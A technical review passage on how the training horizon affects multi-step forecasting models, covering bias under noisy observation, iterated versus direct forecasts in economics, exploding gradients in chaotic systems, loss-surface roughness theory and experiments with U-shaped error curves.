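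A one-step model can match the best five-step coefficient, 0.47, if we fit it to step five alone. The fit gives $\theta=0.86$, the fifth root of 0.47, but this value of $\theta$ is too large for step one. Minimising the rollout loss over all five steps gives $\theta=0.84$. The errors below are fractions of the variance of $y$, so always predicting the average would give an error of 1.

| | Coefficient, step 1 | Coefficient, step 5 | Error, step 1 | Error, step 5 | Mean error, steps 1–5 |
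|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step loss | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.482 | 0.855 | 0.685 |
| Rollout loss, K = 5 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.496 | 0.780 | 0.649 |
| One-step model fitted to step 5 only | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.501 | 0.777 | 0.651 |
| Direct prediction | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.482 | 0.777 | 0.645 |

On average over the five steps, the rollout loss closes about nine tenths of the gap between the one-step loss and direct prediction. It reduces accuracy at step one, but only slightly here. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues have a theorem on how far minima for long horizons transfer to short ones.

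These figures assume unlimited data, but direct prediction is still clearly more accurate with only 100 readings. At that sample size, estimation error adds roughly 0.02 to the five-step error of the one-step fit and 0.03 to that of direct prediction. This difference is much smaller than the one-step fit's bias of 0.078.

### Why the ranking reverses

Somalwar and colleagues compare three ways to train a linear model that uses a partial or noisy measurement as if it were the full state. They prove that direct prediction always has the lowest bias and the one-step loss the highest, though all three can tie (Proposition III.4).

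For the proof, we collect the coefficients for all the forecast steps in one matrix. Given unlimited data, direct training finds the matrix with the lowest total error over those steps. Rollout training minimises the same total error, but only among matrices whose later blocks are powers of the first. One-step training also produces a matrix of this restricted kind, but chooses it to minimise the error at step one. Direct training's total error is therefore at most that of rollout training, because it searches a larger set of matrices. Rollout training's total error is in turn at most that of one-step training, because it finds the best matrix in the restricted set. This ordering applies to the total error over the steps used in training, and may not hold at any single step or for longer forecasts.

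To test this, they hid the second variable of their two-variable system, added noise to readings of the first, and removed the control input. With five steps and the same three values of $a$, direct prediction now had the lowest error, followed by the rollout loss and then the one-step loss.

The one-step fit can also be wrong in the other direction, with a state that decays too slowly. In their Example III.1, both variables keep 0.9 of their value at each step, the second also feeds into the first, and the model receives only a noisy reading of the first. The spectral radius, which is the size of a linear system's largest eigenvalue and the factor by which its state shrinks per step in the long run, is 0.9 for the true system but 0.99 for the fitted one-step model. The hidden variable pushes the first one in the same direction for many steps, so successive readings are nearly equal, and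 the one-step fit models this as slow decay in the first variable itself.

The mistake is harmless over one step, since 0.99 is the best coefficient at that horizon. After twenty steps, the rollout multiplies the starting reading by 0.80 when the best coefficient is 0.37, so its squared error is about 5% higher than that of always predicting the average. Somalwar and colleagues found that the gap in bias between the one-step loss and direct prediction grew with the horizon over moderate distances. The gap can't grow indefinitely, because both forecasts eventually approach the average.

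Another experiment used a nonlinear system in which the square of one variable drives the other, with 300 data points and horizons from 5 to 25 steps. The models were linear in a suitable set of features. The two rankings were the same as before, with the one-step loss best under full observation and direct prediction best when the model received only noisy measurements of one variable.

More accurate forecasts do not always give better control. Somalwar and colleagues used each predictor to choose control inputs over a twenty-step plan. With full observation, the one-step loss gave better control than the rollout loss, as their theory suggests. Direct prediction also gave better control than the rollout loss, although its forecasts were less accurate. With partial observation and $a=0.75$, only the controller based on direct prediction stabilised the system.

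The reversal depends on the direct model being able to represent everything a rollout can. This is true of the linear predictors above, but applying a nonlinear model repeatedly produces a more complex function than the model itself. For example, if the true system squares its state at each step, its two-step map is $x^4$. A quadratic direct model cannot represent that map, although a quadratic one-step model can reproduce it when applied twice.

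In *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, Green, Day and colleagues (2025) conclude for this reason that either method can have the lower bias when the model is nonlinear. They trained neural networks with two hidden units to forecast two steps ahead on ETTm1, a standard forecasting dataset. The rolled-out networks had lower error on average than the direct ones, but their error varied more between runs. This is the opposite of the usual account, in which rollouts have high bias and low variance.

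For linear models, Green and colleagues report no difference in bias. This can be reconciled with Somalwar and colleagues' result, because Green and colleagues ask only whether some one-step model matches the best direct predictor at a single forecast distance. In the noisy example, the model with $\theta=0.86$ does, but one-step training doesn't find it, and it isn't the best model for the other four steps. There are exceptions even at a single distance. With only one past reading as input, a two-step rollout has coefficient $\theta^2$, which can't be negative for real $\theta$, so it cannot match a direct predictor whose coefficient is negative. Both groups find that measurement noise favours direct prediction and disturbances within the system favour rollouts.

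### More history instead of a longer horizon

The bias in the noisy example arises because one reading is a poor substitute for the state. Earlier readings also contain information about the state, so a model that receives them can average out some of the noise. The table gives the five-step error when the model receives the last one, two or four readings.

| Readings used | One-step loss, then rollout | Direct prediction |
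|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.855 | 0.777 |
| 2 | 0.772 | 0.762 |
| 4 | 0.759 | 0.759 |

With two readings, one-step training gives a better five-step forecast than any forecast from one reading. With four readings, it matches direct prediction to three decimals, and no linear forecast from an unlimited history would be noticeably better. The fitted weights are 0.49, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.04, from the latest reading to the oldest.

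If the model receives enough history, its one-step errors are again unpredictable from its inputs. The problem is then close to the fully observed case, where the one-step loss was the most efficient, and there is almost no bias left for a longer training horizon to remove. But history helps only where past readings contain the missing information, and each reading included adds parameters to estimate.

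In *Local Projections or VARs?*, Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues (2025) simulate this trade-off by estimating the effect of a shock on later values of a series. They use 240 observations of a process with a small amount of extra memory that a model with one lag (one past value as input) misses. With four lags, the rolled-out estimate was almost unbiased up to four steps ahead, but its variance rose to essentially that of the direct estimate. *Double Robustness of Local Projections and Some Unpleasant VARithmetic* (2024) gives the general rule that removing the bias at longer distances takes more lags.

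### Iterated and direct forecasts in economics

Economists call the rollout of a one-step model an iterated forecast. The idea that direct forecasts might be better goes back at least to 1961. By the early 2000s, theorists tended to favour direct forecasts because they didn't expect a regression on a few past values to be exactly right.

Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, tested this on 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002, including output, employment, interest rates and prices. At each date they fitted the models only to earlier data and forecast up to 24 months ahead. The table gives the mean ratio of the direct method's squared error to the iterated method's, so values above 1 mean that the iterated method was more accurate on average.

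| | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All series, 4 lags | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| All series, 12 lags | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Prices, wages and money, 4 lags | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Prices, wages and money, 12 lags | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

Iterated forecasts were usually slightly more accurate than direct forecasts, and their advantage grew with the forecast distance. Marcellino and colleagues compared eight methods, four of them iterated. An iterated method had the lowest error for 70% of series at three months and 81% at 24 months. The theory is correct that direct forecasts are more robust, but here their extra variance increased the error more than their lower bias reduced it.

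Prices, wages and money were the exception, since direct forecasting had an advantage for these series with four lags, though not with twelve. Marcellino and colleagues attribute this to a large moving-average component, meaning that past shocks affect later values in a way that only a regression with many lags can capture. A process seen through measurement noise also has such a component, which is why using four readings in the model above left no bias for direct prediction to correct.

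Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann reach a similar conclusion from theory and simulations in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*. Iterated forecasts are more accurate in small samples and at long horizons, where estimation error matters most, while direct forecasts may be more accurate when the model's dynamics are wrong.

In a later study of US data, *An Empirical Investigation of Direct and Iterated Multistep Conditional Forecasts*, McCracken and McGillicuddy (2017) found that the better method depended on the period and the variable. They forecast one variable given the future path of another, such as inflation given interest rates. Over the period that Marcellino and colleagues used, iteration was again slightly better. When they added data from 2003 to 2016, or used only data from the calmer period that began in 1984, direct forecasts improved markedly.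 Direct forecasts were then clearly better for prices, wages and money, while neither method was much better for other variables.

Misspecification does not explain the change well, since tests found less of it in the calmer period. McCracken and McGillicuddy found some evidence that the change occurred because the direct models are simpler. An iterated forecast of this kind needs a model of both variables, whereas a direct one needs a single equation for each distance. So direct forecasting may have the lower variance in this setting, though it usually has the higher.

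Li, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2021), in *Local Projections vs. VARs*, estimated the effects of economic shocks in thousands of simulated processes that resemble US data. They found the familiar trade-off, with direct estimates having lower bias than iterated ones but much higher variance at intermediate and long horizons. Montiel Olea and colleagues conclude that iterated models with few lags usually have the lower mean squared error. They still recommend direct estimates, or iterated ones with very many lags, because economists also need reliable confidence intervals.

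Montiel Olea and colleagues argue that a one-step model can look right and still be badly biased further ahead. Suppose past shocks explain only 1% of the variance of the model's one-step errors, there are 100 observations, and the iterated estimate has a standard error 0.4 times that of the direct one. The iterated estimate's bias can then be as large as 2.3 of its own standard errors. This is a worst case, but they note that standard tests would probably not detect it. A low one-step error is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of a long rollout, even before accounting for exposure bias.

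The economic evidence supports iterating a one-step model that has enough lags, and using direct forecasts when a short history leaves a substantial bias. The size of that bias varies by dataset, which is why the survey *Forecasting* (2020) calls the choice an empirical question. As a compromise, some statisticians suggest fitting the parameters to one-step errors but choosing the number of lags by the error of the rolled-out forecasts. Marcellino and colleagues mention this method but did not test it.

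Iteration also requires a forecast of every input. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), which compares ways of predicting how much market prices will vary, iterates five of its econometric models and cites the 2006 study in support. It fits three others directly because they use extra inputs, such as measures of sudden price jumps, and iterating them would require a separate model to forecast each one.

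## Why the loss becomes harder to minimise as the horizon grows

The previous section assumed that training finds the lowest point of the loss. Gradient descent only follows the local slope, so whether it reaches that point depends on the shape of the loss between there and the starting parameters. A longer training horizon changes this shape because the same parameters act at every step of a rollout, and their effects at each step carry through the later ones.

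### The gradient of a rollout

Let $\hat x(k)=f^k(x(0),\theta)$ be the prediction after $k$ steps and let $s_k$ be its derivative with respect to one parameter $\theta$. Changing the parameter affects the next prediction directly, because the model uses $\theta$ in that step, and indirectly, because the input to the step has already changed:

$$s_{k+1}=J_k\,s_k+p_k .$$

Here $J_k$ is the model's Jacobian at $\hat x(k)$, and $p_k$ is the direct effect, $\partial f/\partial\theta$ at the same point. Since $s_0=0$, after $K$ steps

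$$s_K=p_{K-1}+\sum_{j=0}^{K-2}J_{K-1}J_{K-2}\cdots J_{j+1}\,p_j .$$

This is the formula for the accumulated error of a rollout, with direct effects in place of one-step errors and the Jacobians taken along the predicted path. The conditions that make errors compound therefore also make predictions sensitive to the parameters. For a single rollout, the gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L_K}{\partial\theta}=\frac{2}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k^{\top}\big(\hat x(k)-x(k)\big),$$

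so each term is a sensitivity multiplied by an error.

With a constant Jacobian and direct effects of 1, the sensitivities are 100 times the errors in the earlier scalar example, so after 50 steps they are about 10 for a Jacobian of 0.9 and over 1,000 for 1.1. With 0.9, the first step contributes only 0.006 of the 10, so the model learns almost nothing about long-range effects even though the whole gradient has not vanished. The whole gradient can vanish in the model $f(x,\theta)=\theta x$, where the direct effect is the current state, which itself shrinks when $\theta<1$. The sensitivity is $K\theta^{K-1}x(0)$, which tends to zero as the horizon grows.

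### Sharp minima and flat regions in linear systems

For the scalar system $x(t+1)=a\,x(t)$ with $x(0)=1$, a model that estimates $a$ as $\theta$ has squared error $(\theta^K-a^K)^2$ at step $K$ alone. The second derivative of this error at its minimum, $\theta=a$, is $2K^2a^{2K-2}$, which is $K^2a^{2K-2}$ times the one-step value. At $K=20$, this factor is about 7 for $a=0.9$ and about 15,000 for $a=1.1$. If we average the error over all twenty steps, as the rollout loss does, the factors are about 11 and 2,800.

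Near a minimum, gradient descent diverges if the learning rate is more than 2 divided by the curvature. With $a=1.1$, the step-20 loss therefore needs a learning rate about 15,000 times smaller than the one-step loss does. However, a sharp minimum also determines the parameter well if training can reach it, because the factor that multiplies the curvature, $K^2a^{2K-2}$, is also the gain in precision from a noisy reading $K$ steps ahead, as described in the previous section.

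The minimum is hard to reach because a learning rate suited to the curvature there can be far too large or too small elsewhere. With $a=1.1$ and $K=20$, the ideal learning rate close to the minimum is about 1/30,000. From $\theta=1.2$, one update at this rate moves the parameter by 1.35, to $-0.15$. There, $\theta^{20}$ is practically zero and the slope is about $6\times10^{-14}$, so training stops. From $\theta=0.9$, the first update moves the parameter in the right direction, but by only 0.0012.

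Farenga and Manzoni (2026), in *Learning to evolve by matching velocities*, derived the full loss for the continuous-time version of this system, $dx/dt=bx$, when the model has a growth rate $\hat b$. They divide the mean squared error by the mean square of the true trajectory, so that a growing state does not inflate the loss by itself. Their formula gives these values for $b=1$:

| Model's growth rate | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
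|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, T = 1 | 0.085 | 0.017 | 0 | 0.024 | 0.19 |
| Loss, T = 10 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0 | 33 | 14,400 |

At $T=1$ the loss slopes gently on both sides of its minimum. At $T=10$ it is nearly flat for $\hat b$ below the true rate and steep for $\hat b$ above it. As the horizon grows further, the slope shrinks exponentially below the true rate and grows exponentially above it. If the true system decays rather than grows, the slope converges to a finite value for every decaying model and grows without bound only for growing models.

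With this normalised loss, the curvature at the minimum approaches $2T^2$ for a growing system. Gradient descent then needs a learning rate proportional to $1/T^2$, and the distance from which Farenga and Manzoni can guarantee convergence shrinks as $1/T$. For a decaying system, the curvature approaches $1/b^2$, so lengthening an already long horizon has little effect on it.

### False minima from the numerical integrator

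A model that learns a rate of change needs a numerical integrator to turn that rate into predictions. The simplest one, explicit Euler, multiplies the state of this linear system by $1+\hat b\,\Delta t$ in each step of length $\Delta t$. Suppose $b=-20$ and $\Delta t=0.2$. The true state shrinks by a factor of $e^{-4}\approx0.018$ per step, and Euler reproduces that factor when $\hat b\approx-4.9$. The model can fit the data exactly with the wrong rate, and its forecasts will be wrong if someone changes the step size or the integrator.

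A longer horizon flattens the loss around this minimum without moving it. For $\hat b=-1$, the Euler factor is 0.8, far from the correct value, yet with $x(0)=1$ the loss falls from 0.61 over one step to 0.17 over ten and 0.017 over a hundred. Farenga and Manzoni prove that, for a decaying system, the loss tends to zero as the horizon grows for every $\hat b$ whose rollout decays under the chosen integrator. In this example, that is every rate between $-10$ and 0.

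This continuum of false minima exists only in the limit of an infinite horizon. At any finite horizon, only isolated values of $\hat b$ fit exactly. The loss also flattens partly because it is averaged over steps. Once the true and predicted states have both decayed to almost nothing, further steps barely change the total error, which stays near 1.75 for $\hat b=-1$, but averaging divides that total by more steps. A larger learning rate could compensate, but it would be dangerous near the edge of the region, beyond which the loss explodes.

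Farenga and Manzoni prove a related result for nonlinear systems with a stable resting point. If the total error of long Euler rollouts that start near that point stays finite, the eigenvalues of the learned Jacobian at that point must lie in a region that depends only on the integrator and its step size. A stable rollout is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the true rates.

### How one minimum becomes many

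In the linear examples, the main difficulty is that the slope is too small or too large, but in nonlinear systems it can also point in the wrong direction. The logistic map, $x(k+1)=\theta\,x(k)\,(1-x(k))$, shows this with a single parameter. The first prediction is linear in $\theta$, the second is cubic, and each further step doubles the degree and adds one, so the $K$-th prediction is a polynomial of degree $2^K-1$. The one-step squared error is a parabola, but at $K=10$ the prediction has degree 1,023 and its squared error could have up to 2,045 turning points.

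The degree only sets an upper limit, but extra minima do appear within a few steps. The table gives predictions from $x(0)=0.5$ when the true value of $\theta$ is 3.78.

| θ | 3.78 (true) | 3.79 | 3.80 | 3.81 | 3.82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | 0.196 | 0.189 | 0.181 | 0.172 | 0.164 |
| Step 5 | 0.311 | 0.268 | 0.230 | 0.197 | 0.172 |
| Step 10 | 0.763 | 0.811 | 0.185 | 0.591 | 0.926 |

At steps 2 and 5, the prediction falls steadily as $\theta$ rises, so the error shows which way to move the parameter. At step 10, the prediction returns to the correct value, 0.763, at two wrong values of $\theta$, one between 3.79 and 3.80 and the other between 3.81 and 3.82, so the squared error at that step is zero at both. Averaging over all ten steps raises the loss there above zero, but can still leave local minima.

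Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues (2019), in *On the smoothness of nonlinear system identification*, tried to recover $\theta=3.78$ from 200 noise-free values of this map by simulating the whole series in one run. They started searches from 15 guesses between 3.2 and 3.9, and none found the true value. Each search stopped near its starting point, after a median of 15 loss evaluations, because there was always a local minimum or other flat point nearby. When they divided the series into linked runs of at most five steps, some searches succeeded, and with runs of two steps they all did.

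Ribeiro and colleagues also proved limits on how steep and how sharply curved the loss over $N$ steps can be. Suppose one step of the model multiplies the distance between two states by at most $L$. If $L>1$, the limit on the slope grows as $L^{2N}$ and the limit on the curvature as $L^{3N}$. If $L=1$, they grow as $N$ and $N^3$, and if $L<1$, they stay constant. These are upper limits, so the loss is guaranteed to stay smooth if $L<1$ but does not necessarily become rough if $L>1$.

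Their pendulum experiments show that the difficulty of minimising the loss depends heavily on the motion in the data, even with the same equations and 1,024 readings in every case. When the pendulum swung gently around its hanging position, most searches recovered the correct parameters. When a controller held it close to upright, or a strong force drove it through full rotations, the loss had many local minima, and searches failed even when they started near the correct parameters.

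### Chaos and exploding gradients

The Lyapunov exponent measures the average growth rate of a product of Jacobians, and the same product appears in the gradient. Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, used this link to prove how gradients behave in the main types of recurrent network:

- If the network settles into a stable fixed point or a stable repeating cycle, its gradients stay bounded.
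- If the network is chaotic, its gradients diverge as the horizon grows, for almost every starting state.
- If its motion is quasi-periodic, meaning that it combines rhythms that never quite repeat together, the Jacobian products may grow or shrink, but not exponentially.

A model needs a positive Lyapunov exponent to reproduce chaos, and a positive exponent makes its gradients grow without bound as the horizon lengthens. Network designs that guarantee bounded gradients do so by ruling out chaos. *Data-driven Random-feature Approximation of Koopman Generators of Nonlinear Continuous-time Systems* (2026) reports this gradient growth in a continuous-time network trained on the Lorenz system, a standard three-variable example of chaos. The growth does not depend on the choice of numerical solver, so the paper attributes it to the dynamics.

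The theorem concerns the model's dynamics, not the data's. A network that has not yet learned chaotic dynamics can have small gradients even when its training data are chaotic, and the gradients then grow as the fit improves.

Large gradients are more of a problem because they may not reliably point towards better parameters. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a loss that adds a fast ripple to a shallow bowl, $(x/10)^2+0.1\sin(cx)$ plus a constant. Suppose that $c=20$ and that random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 shifts $x$. Averaged over the noise, the ripple cancels and the slope at $x=1$ is 0.02. But the slopes of individual samples have a standard deviation of about 1.4, so reducing the standard error of their mean to 0.02 takes about 5,000 samples. A ripple twice as fast requires about 20,000. In a chaotic rollout, the ripples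 can become exponentially steeper as the horizon grows, and the number of samples needed then grows exponentially too.

When Metz and colleagues trained a controller for a simulated walking robot with the randomness fixed, the loss along a line through parameter space was smooth for short rollouts and jagged for long ones. Averaging over many random seeds made an eight-step loss much smoother, but the variance of the gradient still grew exponentially with the length of the rollout. This growth also depended on the parameters. In a second experiment, on a learned optimisation algorithm, the loss was smooth along many random directions, and the researchers chose their example from ten candidates because it showed the instability clearly.

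Clipping, a common remedy for exploding gradients, limits the size of each update. *PIPPS* (2019), a paper on learning control policies, explains that clipping does not help if the variance is the problem, because the direction of the update is then close to random. Mikhaeil and colleagues trained networks to reproduce chaotic systems and found that clipping was a poor substitute for limiting rollout length.

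Gradient variance does not always keep growing with the horizon when a rollout includes a collision or another abrupt event. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026), a survey of simulators that can compute gradients, tested a chain launched at a wall. When the chain bounced once and moved away, the spread of gradients across slightly different launches stopped growing. With two walls, the spread kept growing over the horizons tested. The survey did not measure a Lyapunov exponent, so the test shows repeated amplification but not necessarily chaos.

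### A theory of the training horizon

Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues combine these ideas into a theory of what happens to the loss as the training horizon $T$ grows. They assume that the system is deterministic and fully observed, and that the data cover all the states it visits. They also restrict the theory to a region of parameter space in which the model is already a good approximation. A parameter setting belongs to this region if the model responds to a small change in its input almost exactly as the true system does:

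$$\big\|f(x+\epsilon r,\theta)-f(x,\theta)-\epsilon\,J(x)\,r\big\|<\epsilon^2 ,$$

where $r$ is a vector of length 1 and $J$ is the Jacobian of the true system. As written, this condition constrains the model's responses but not its predictions, although the proofs assume that the predictions are close to the truth too. An untrained network will generally not meet the condition, so the theory does not describe the early stages of training.

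Within this region, the model's Jacobians are close to the system's, so the gradient grows at the same rate as perturbations to the system. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues derive growth of $e^{\lambda T}$ for chaotic systems and $\omega T$ for limit cycles, which are closed orbits to which nearby trajectories return. Here $\omega$ is the frequency of the cycle. Growth is linear for limit cycles because a model that rotates slightly too fast gets further ahead by the same angle in every cycle.

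This is compatible with the proof by Mikhaeil and colleagues that stable cycles have bounded gradients, because the two results describe different kinds of cycle. In theirs, the network visits a fixed set of points in order, and any small displacement dies out. When we sample a continuous orbit at regular intervals, a displacement away from the orbit dies out, but one along it persists, because nothing restores the timing. In most cases the samples never repeat exactly, so they are more like quasi-periodic motion, for which gradients can grow slowly.

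### Curvature and transfer between horizons

A corollary extends the growth rates to the total curvature at a minimum, again giving $e^{\lambda T}$ for chaos and $\omega T$ for limit cycles. These rates look too low for a model that fits exactly, because the curvature at a zero-error minimum depends on the square of the sensitivity and so should grow at least as fast as $e^{2\lambda T}$ and $(\omega T)^2$. The scalar system is outside the theory because its state is unbounded, but it shows the difference. At $K=20$ with $a=1.1$, $e^{\lambda T}$ is $1.1^{20}\approx6.7$, while the curvature actually grows by a factor of about 15,000. The discrepancy arises because the proof applies the gradient's growth rate right next to the minimum, a region that the gradient result explicitly excludes.

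The next theorem compares a minimum $\theta_l$ found with a short horizon $T_l$ and a minimum $\theta_h$ found with a longer one $T_h$. It considers the ratio

$$r=\frac{L_{T_h}(\theta_l)-L_{T_h}(\theta_h)}{L_{T_l}(\theta_h)-L_{T_l}(\theta_l)},$$

which is the improvement in the long-horizon loss from moving to $\theta_h$, divided by the resulting damage to the short-horizon loss. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues derive that this ratio grows as $e^{\lambda(T_h-T_l)}$ for chaotic systems and in proportion to $\omega(T_h-T_l)$ for limit cycles. They conclude that minima for long horizons work well at short ones, but not the reverse.

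In the doubling series with a bad last reading, moving from the one-step fit to the three-step fit gives a ratio of about 6, which favours the longer horizon. But the move also more than doubles the one-step loss. Losses over long horizons tend to be larger numbers, so a high ratio does not guarantee good short-range forecasts.

The theorem also assumes that training with the long horizon leads from $\theta_l$ to $\theta_h$, and that training with the short horizon leads from $\theta_h$ back to $\theta_l$. It therefore describes the benefit of a long-horizon minimum that gradient descent can reach, but does not establish whether gradient descent can reach one.

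### Roughness

The last theorem addresses that difficulty by measuring roughness as the number of minima and maxima of the loss along a straight line between two parameter settings. If the states stay within bounds, the loss cannot exceed a certain maximum. If the slope along the line also keeps growing with $T$, the total rise and fall of the loss must eventually exceed this maximum many times over, so the loss has to keep changing direction. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues conclude that the number of turning points grows as $e^{\lambda T}$ for chaotic systems and as $\omega T$ for limit cycles, in both cases multiplied by the length of the line.

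The theorems state all these rates in $\mathcal O$ notation, which normally denotes an upper bound and so could not show that the loss must become rougher. The appendix does make this stronger claim, and the proof of the roughness theorem explicitly ends with a lower bound. The proof correctly counts turning points, since a bounded curve that travels far enough up and down must have many of them. Its weaker step is to assume that the slope along the chosen line grows as fast as the full gradient. This can fail, for example, when the two settings differ only in a weight that has no effect on the output, because the loss is then constant along the line at every horizon.

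The proof also infers a growing gradient from growing Jacobian products without ruling out that gradients from different starting points cancel. As in the walking robot example, individual gradients can explode while the average loss stays smooth. The theory includes a similar effect. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues describe the loss in the limit of an infinite horizon as a fractal, on which gradient descent would fail, but the volume that this surface fills shrinks as $1/\sqrt M$ for $M$ data points. They also argue that every imperfect model of a chaotic system has roughly the same expected error at extreme horizons. With plenty of data, the loss may therefore be hard to minimise because it resembles a plateau with fine ripples and a narrow pit at the solution, rather than a range of deep valleys.

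Turning points on a line need not be local minima in the full parameter space. For example, the function $(v-\sin 10u)^2+u^2/100$ has its only minimum at $u=v=0$, the lowest point of a winding valley. Along the straight line $v=0$, from $u=0$ to $u=3$, the function has nine further dips where the line crosses the valley floor. Gradient descent could follow the valley around the bends instead of getting trapped in these dips, although it would probably be slow. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. With a single parameter, as in the logistic map, the line is the whole space, so the dips are local minima.

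### Measurements of the loss surface

Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues measured gradients, transfer and roughness in neural networks trained on four simulated systems: the Lorenz system, a double pendulum, a limit cycle and a food web of seven species.

| | Gradient growth with T | Transfer ratio | Turning points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | Exponential | Inconclusive | Increase, then level off |
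| Double pendulum | Exponential | Roughly exponential | Increase, then level off |
| Limit cycle | Linear | Roughly linear | Increase |
| Food web | Linear | Roughly exponential | Increase |

The gradient measurements support the theory best. The food web seems to be an exception, because it is chaotic but its gradients grew linearly. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues note that it resembles a limit cycle over short times, which is a plausible explanation. Exponential growth also looks nearly linear while $T$ is much shorter than the Lyapunov time. Knowing that a system is chaotic is therefore not enough to predict how quickly training will become difficult, because the chaos only matters once the horizon is long enough relative to the Lyapunov time.

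The transfer results, for which the researchers trained each network on single steps and then on longer horizons, are less consistent. The ratio rose for all four systems, but its growth in the food web looked exponential. In the theory, the ratio grows because the gradient does, so the food web's ratio and gradient measurements do not fit together well. The researchers note that the measured losses also depend on how accurately the optimiser finds each minimum.

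Roughness was measured by counting the loss's turning points along the line between two parameter settings from late in one-step training. The count rose with the horizon in every system. It levelled off for the Lorenz system and the double pendulum, the two systems with exponentially growing gradients, because the loss was evaluated at points too far apart to reveal finer ripples. The counts therefore confirm that roughness increases, but not that it increases exponentially.

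A further experiment on the food web varied the learning rate. The highest learning rate at which networks could learn fell as the horizon grew. This is consistent with the growth in curvature, although a rougher loss could have the same effect.

### When the model is exactly right

The theory has a different implication for mechanistic models, in which the equations are known and only a few parameters are unknown. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues generated data from each of the four systems and evaluated the loss of the same equations while changing one parameter at a time. At short horizons, the loss was mostly flat with one minimum. At long horizons it became steeper and had many minima, and at extremely long ones it was similar for almost all parameter values. The loss became rough at much longer horizons than it did for the neural networks, because the forecasts of a nearly correct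 mechanistic model take longer to diverge from the data.

With exact equations and perfect data, the true parameters give zero loss at every horizon. Lengthening the horizon then only makes this minimum harder to find, so the shortest possible horizon is best.

This no longer follows if the equations are incomplete or the data contain measurement noise. A longer horizon can then reduce the bias or the variance of the fit, as the previous section showed. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues cite earlier studies of imperfect mechanistic models with noisy data that found a horizon trade-off similar to the one for neural networks.

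## Experiments that vary the training horizon

A longer training horizon can give the loss better minima, but it also makes them harder to reach. If both effects matter, forecast error should fall at first as the horizon grows and then rise. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues tested this by training the same type of network with many horizons and measuring each version's forecast error a fixed distance ahead.

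### U-shaped error curves

They trained residual multilayer perceptrons, which are plain feedforward networks with shortcut connections around their layers, on simulations of the Lorenz system, the double pendulum, the limit cycle and the food web. Each run continued until the network seemed to have converged or a generous time limit ran out. They took the lowest validation error from each run and plotted the median for each training horizon.

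The curves were U-shaped in all four systems, so the best training horizon was longer than one step but shorter than the longest tested. Each evaluation horizon had its own curve, and the lowest point was rarely where the training and evaluation horizons were equal.

The researchers then tried three more realistic datasets. The networks predicted near-surface winds from ClimSim, a climate simulation, in 20-minute steps. They also predicted coarse global maps of sea surface temperature, taken from a US government record, in ten-day steps, and Amazon's share price from 1997 to 2017. The evaluation horizon was five steps for both winds (100 minutes) and sea temperatures (50 days). In all three datasets, the best training horizon was longer than one step and different from the evaluation horizon, though the share-price errors varied widely between runs.

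These results fit the theory, but missing information could also explain why one-step training did badly on the realistic data. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues say ClimSim meets all their assumptions, including that the model receives the full state. However, their networks received only the winds, and future winds also depend on pressure, temperature and much else. The sea temperature networks likewise received no data on currents or weather. For linear systems with missing information, Somalwar and colleagues proved that the rollout loss has no more bias than the one-step loss, and usually less. Their proof doesn't depend on the shape of the loss surface.

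In *RTS Smoother-Guided Learning of Physics-Based Neural Differential Models*, Demirkaya, Stratis and colleagues (2026) explain how missing information can mislead one-step training. They modelled the reactions by which yeast breaks down sugar, with measurements of every chemical except one. A mistake in the equation for the unmeasured chemical barely affects the measured ones after a single step, but it spreads to them over several steps. A model trained with a horizon of one step soon drifted from the true trajectory, while one trained with a horizon of 50 stayed closer. The evidence is a single plotted rollout of the unmeasured chemical, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not show how large the effect usually is.

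### Why the best horizon differs from the evaluation horizon

Part of the mismatch between the two horizons comes from how the loss is defined. On the simulated systems, the researchers measured error at the end of the forecast, but the rollout loss averages the error over every step up to $K$. With $K=5$, the predictions in that average are only three steps ahead on average.

In the earlier example of a process observed with noise, training with $K=5$ gave $\theta=0.84$, although 0.86 was best for a five-step forecast. Getting 0.86 requires a $K$ of nine or ten. The best training horizon in this example is therefore about twice the evaluation horizon, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

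The training horizon with the lowest error can also differ from the evaluation horizon by chance. If ten training horizons worked equally well, random differences between runs would make the two match only one time in ten. A mismatch is therefore informative only if the differences in error between training horizons are large compared with the variation between runs.

The same caution applies to a study of direct prediction, *To See Far, Look Close* (Ma, Mu and colleagues, 2026), which varied how many steps a model outputs at once when it forecasts series such as electricity data, weather and road traffic. This output length is usually set equal to the evaluation horizon. The study also tried shorter outputs, feeding each block of predictions back into the model until the forecast was long enough. The best results came from output lengths that differed from the evaluation horizon, especially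 96 or 192 steps. But the study compared four lengths, including the conventional one, so the best of them could not have been worse than the conventional choice.

Their comparison at a fixed distance is more convincing. Models trained to output 720 steps were less accurate over the first 96 than models trained to output only 96. Ma and colleagues attribute this to conflicting gradients, where those from distant steps dominate training and the near steps are fitted poorly. Direct prediction has no chain of Jacobians to make gradients explode, so a long horizon can evidently cause difficulty in other ways too.

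### Compute, noise and the cost of searching

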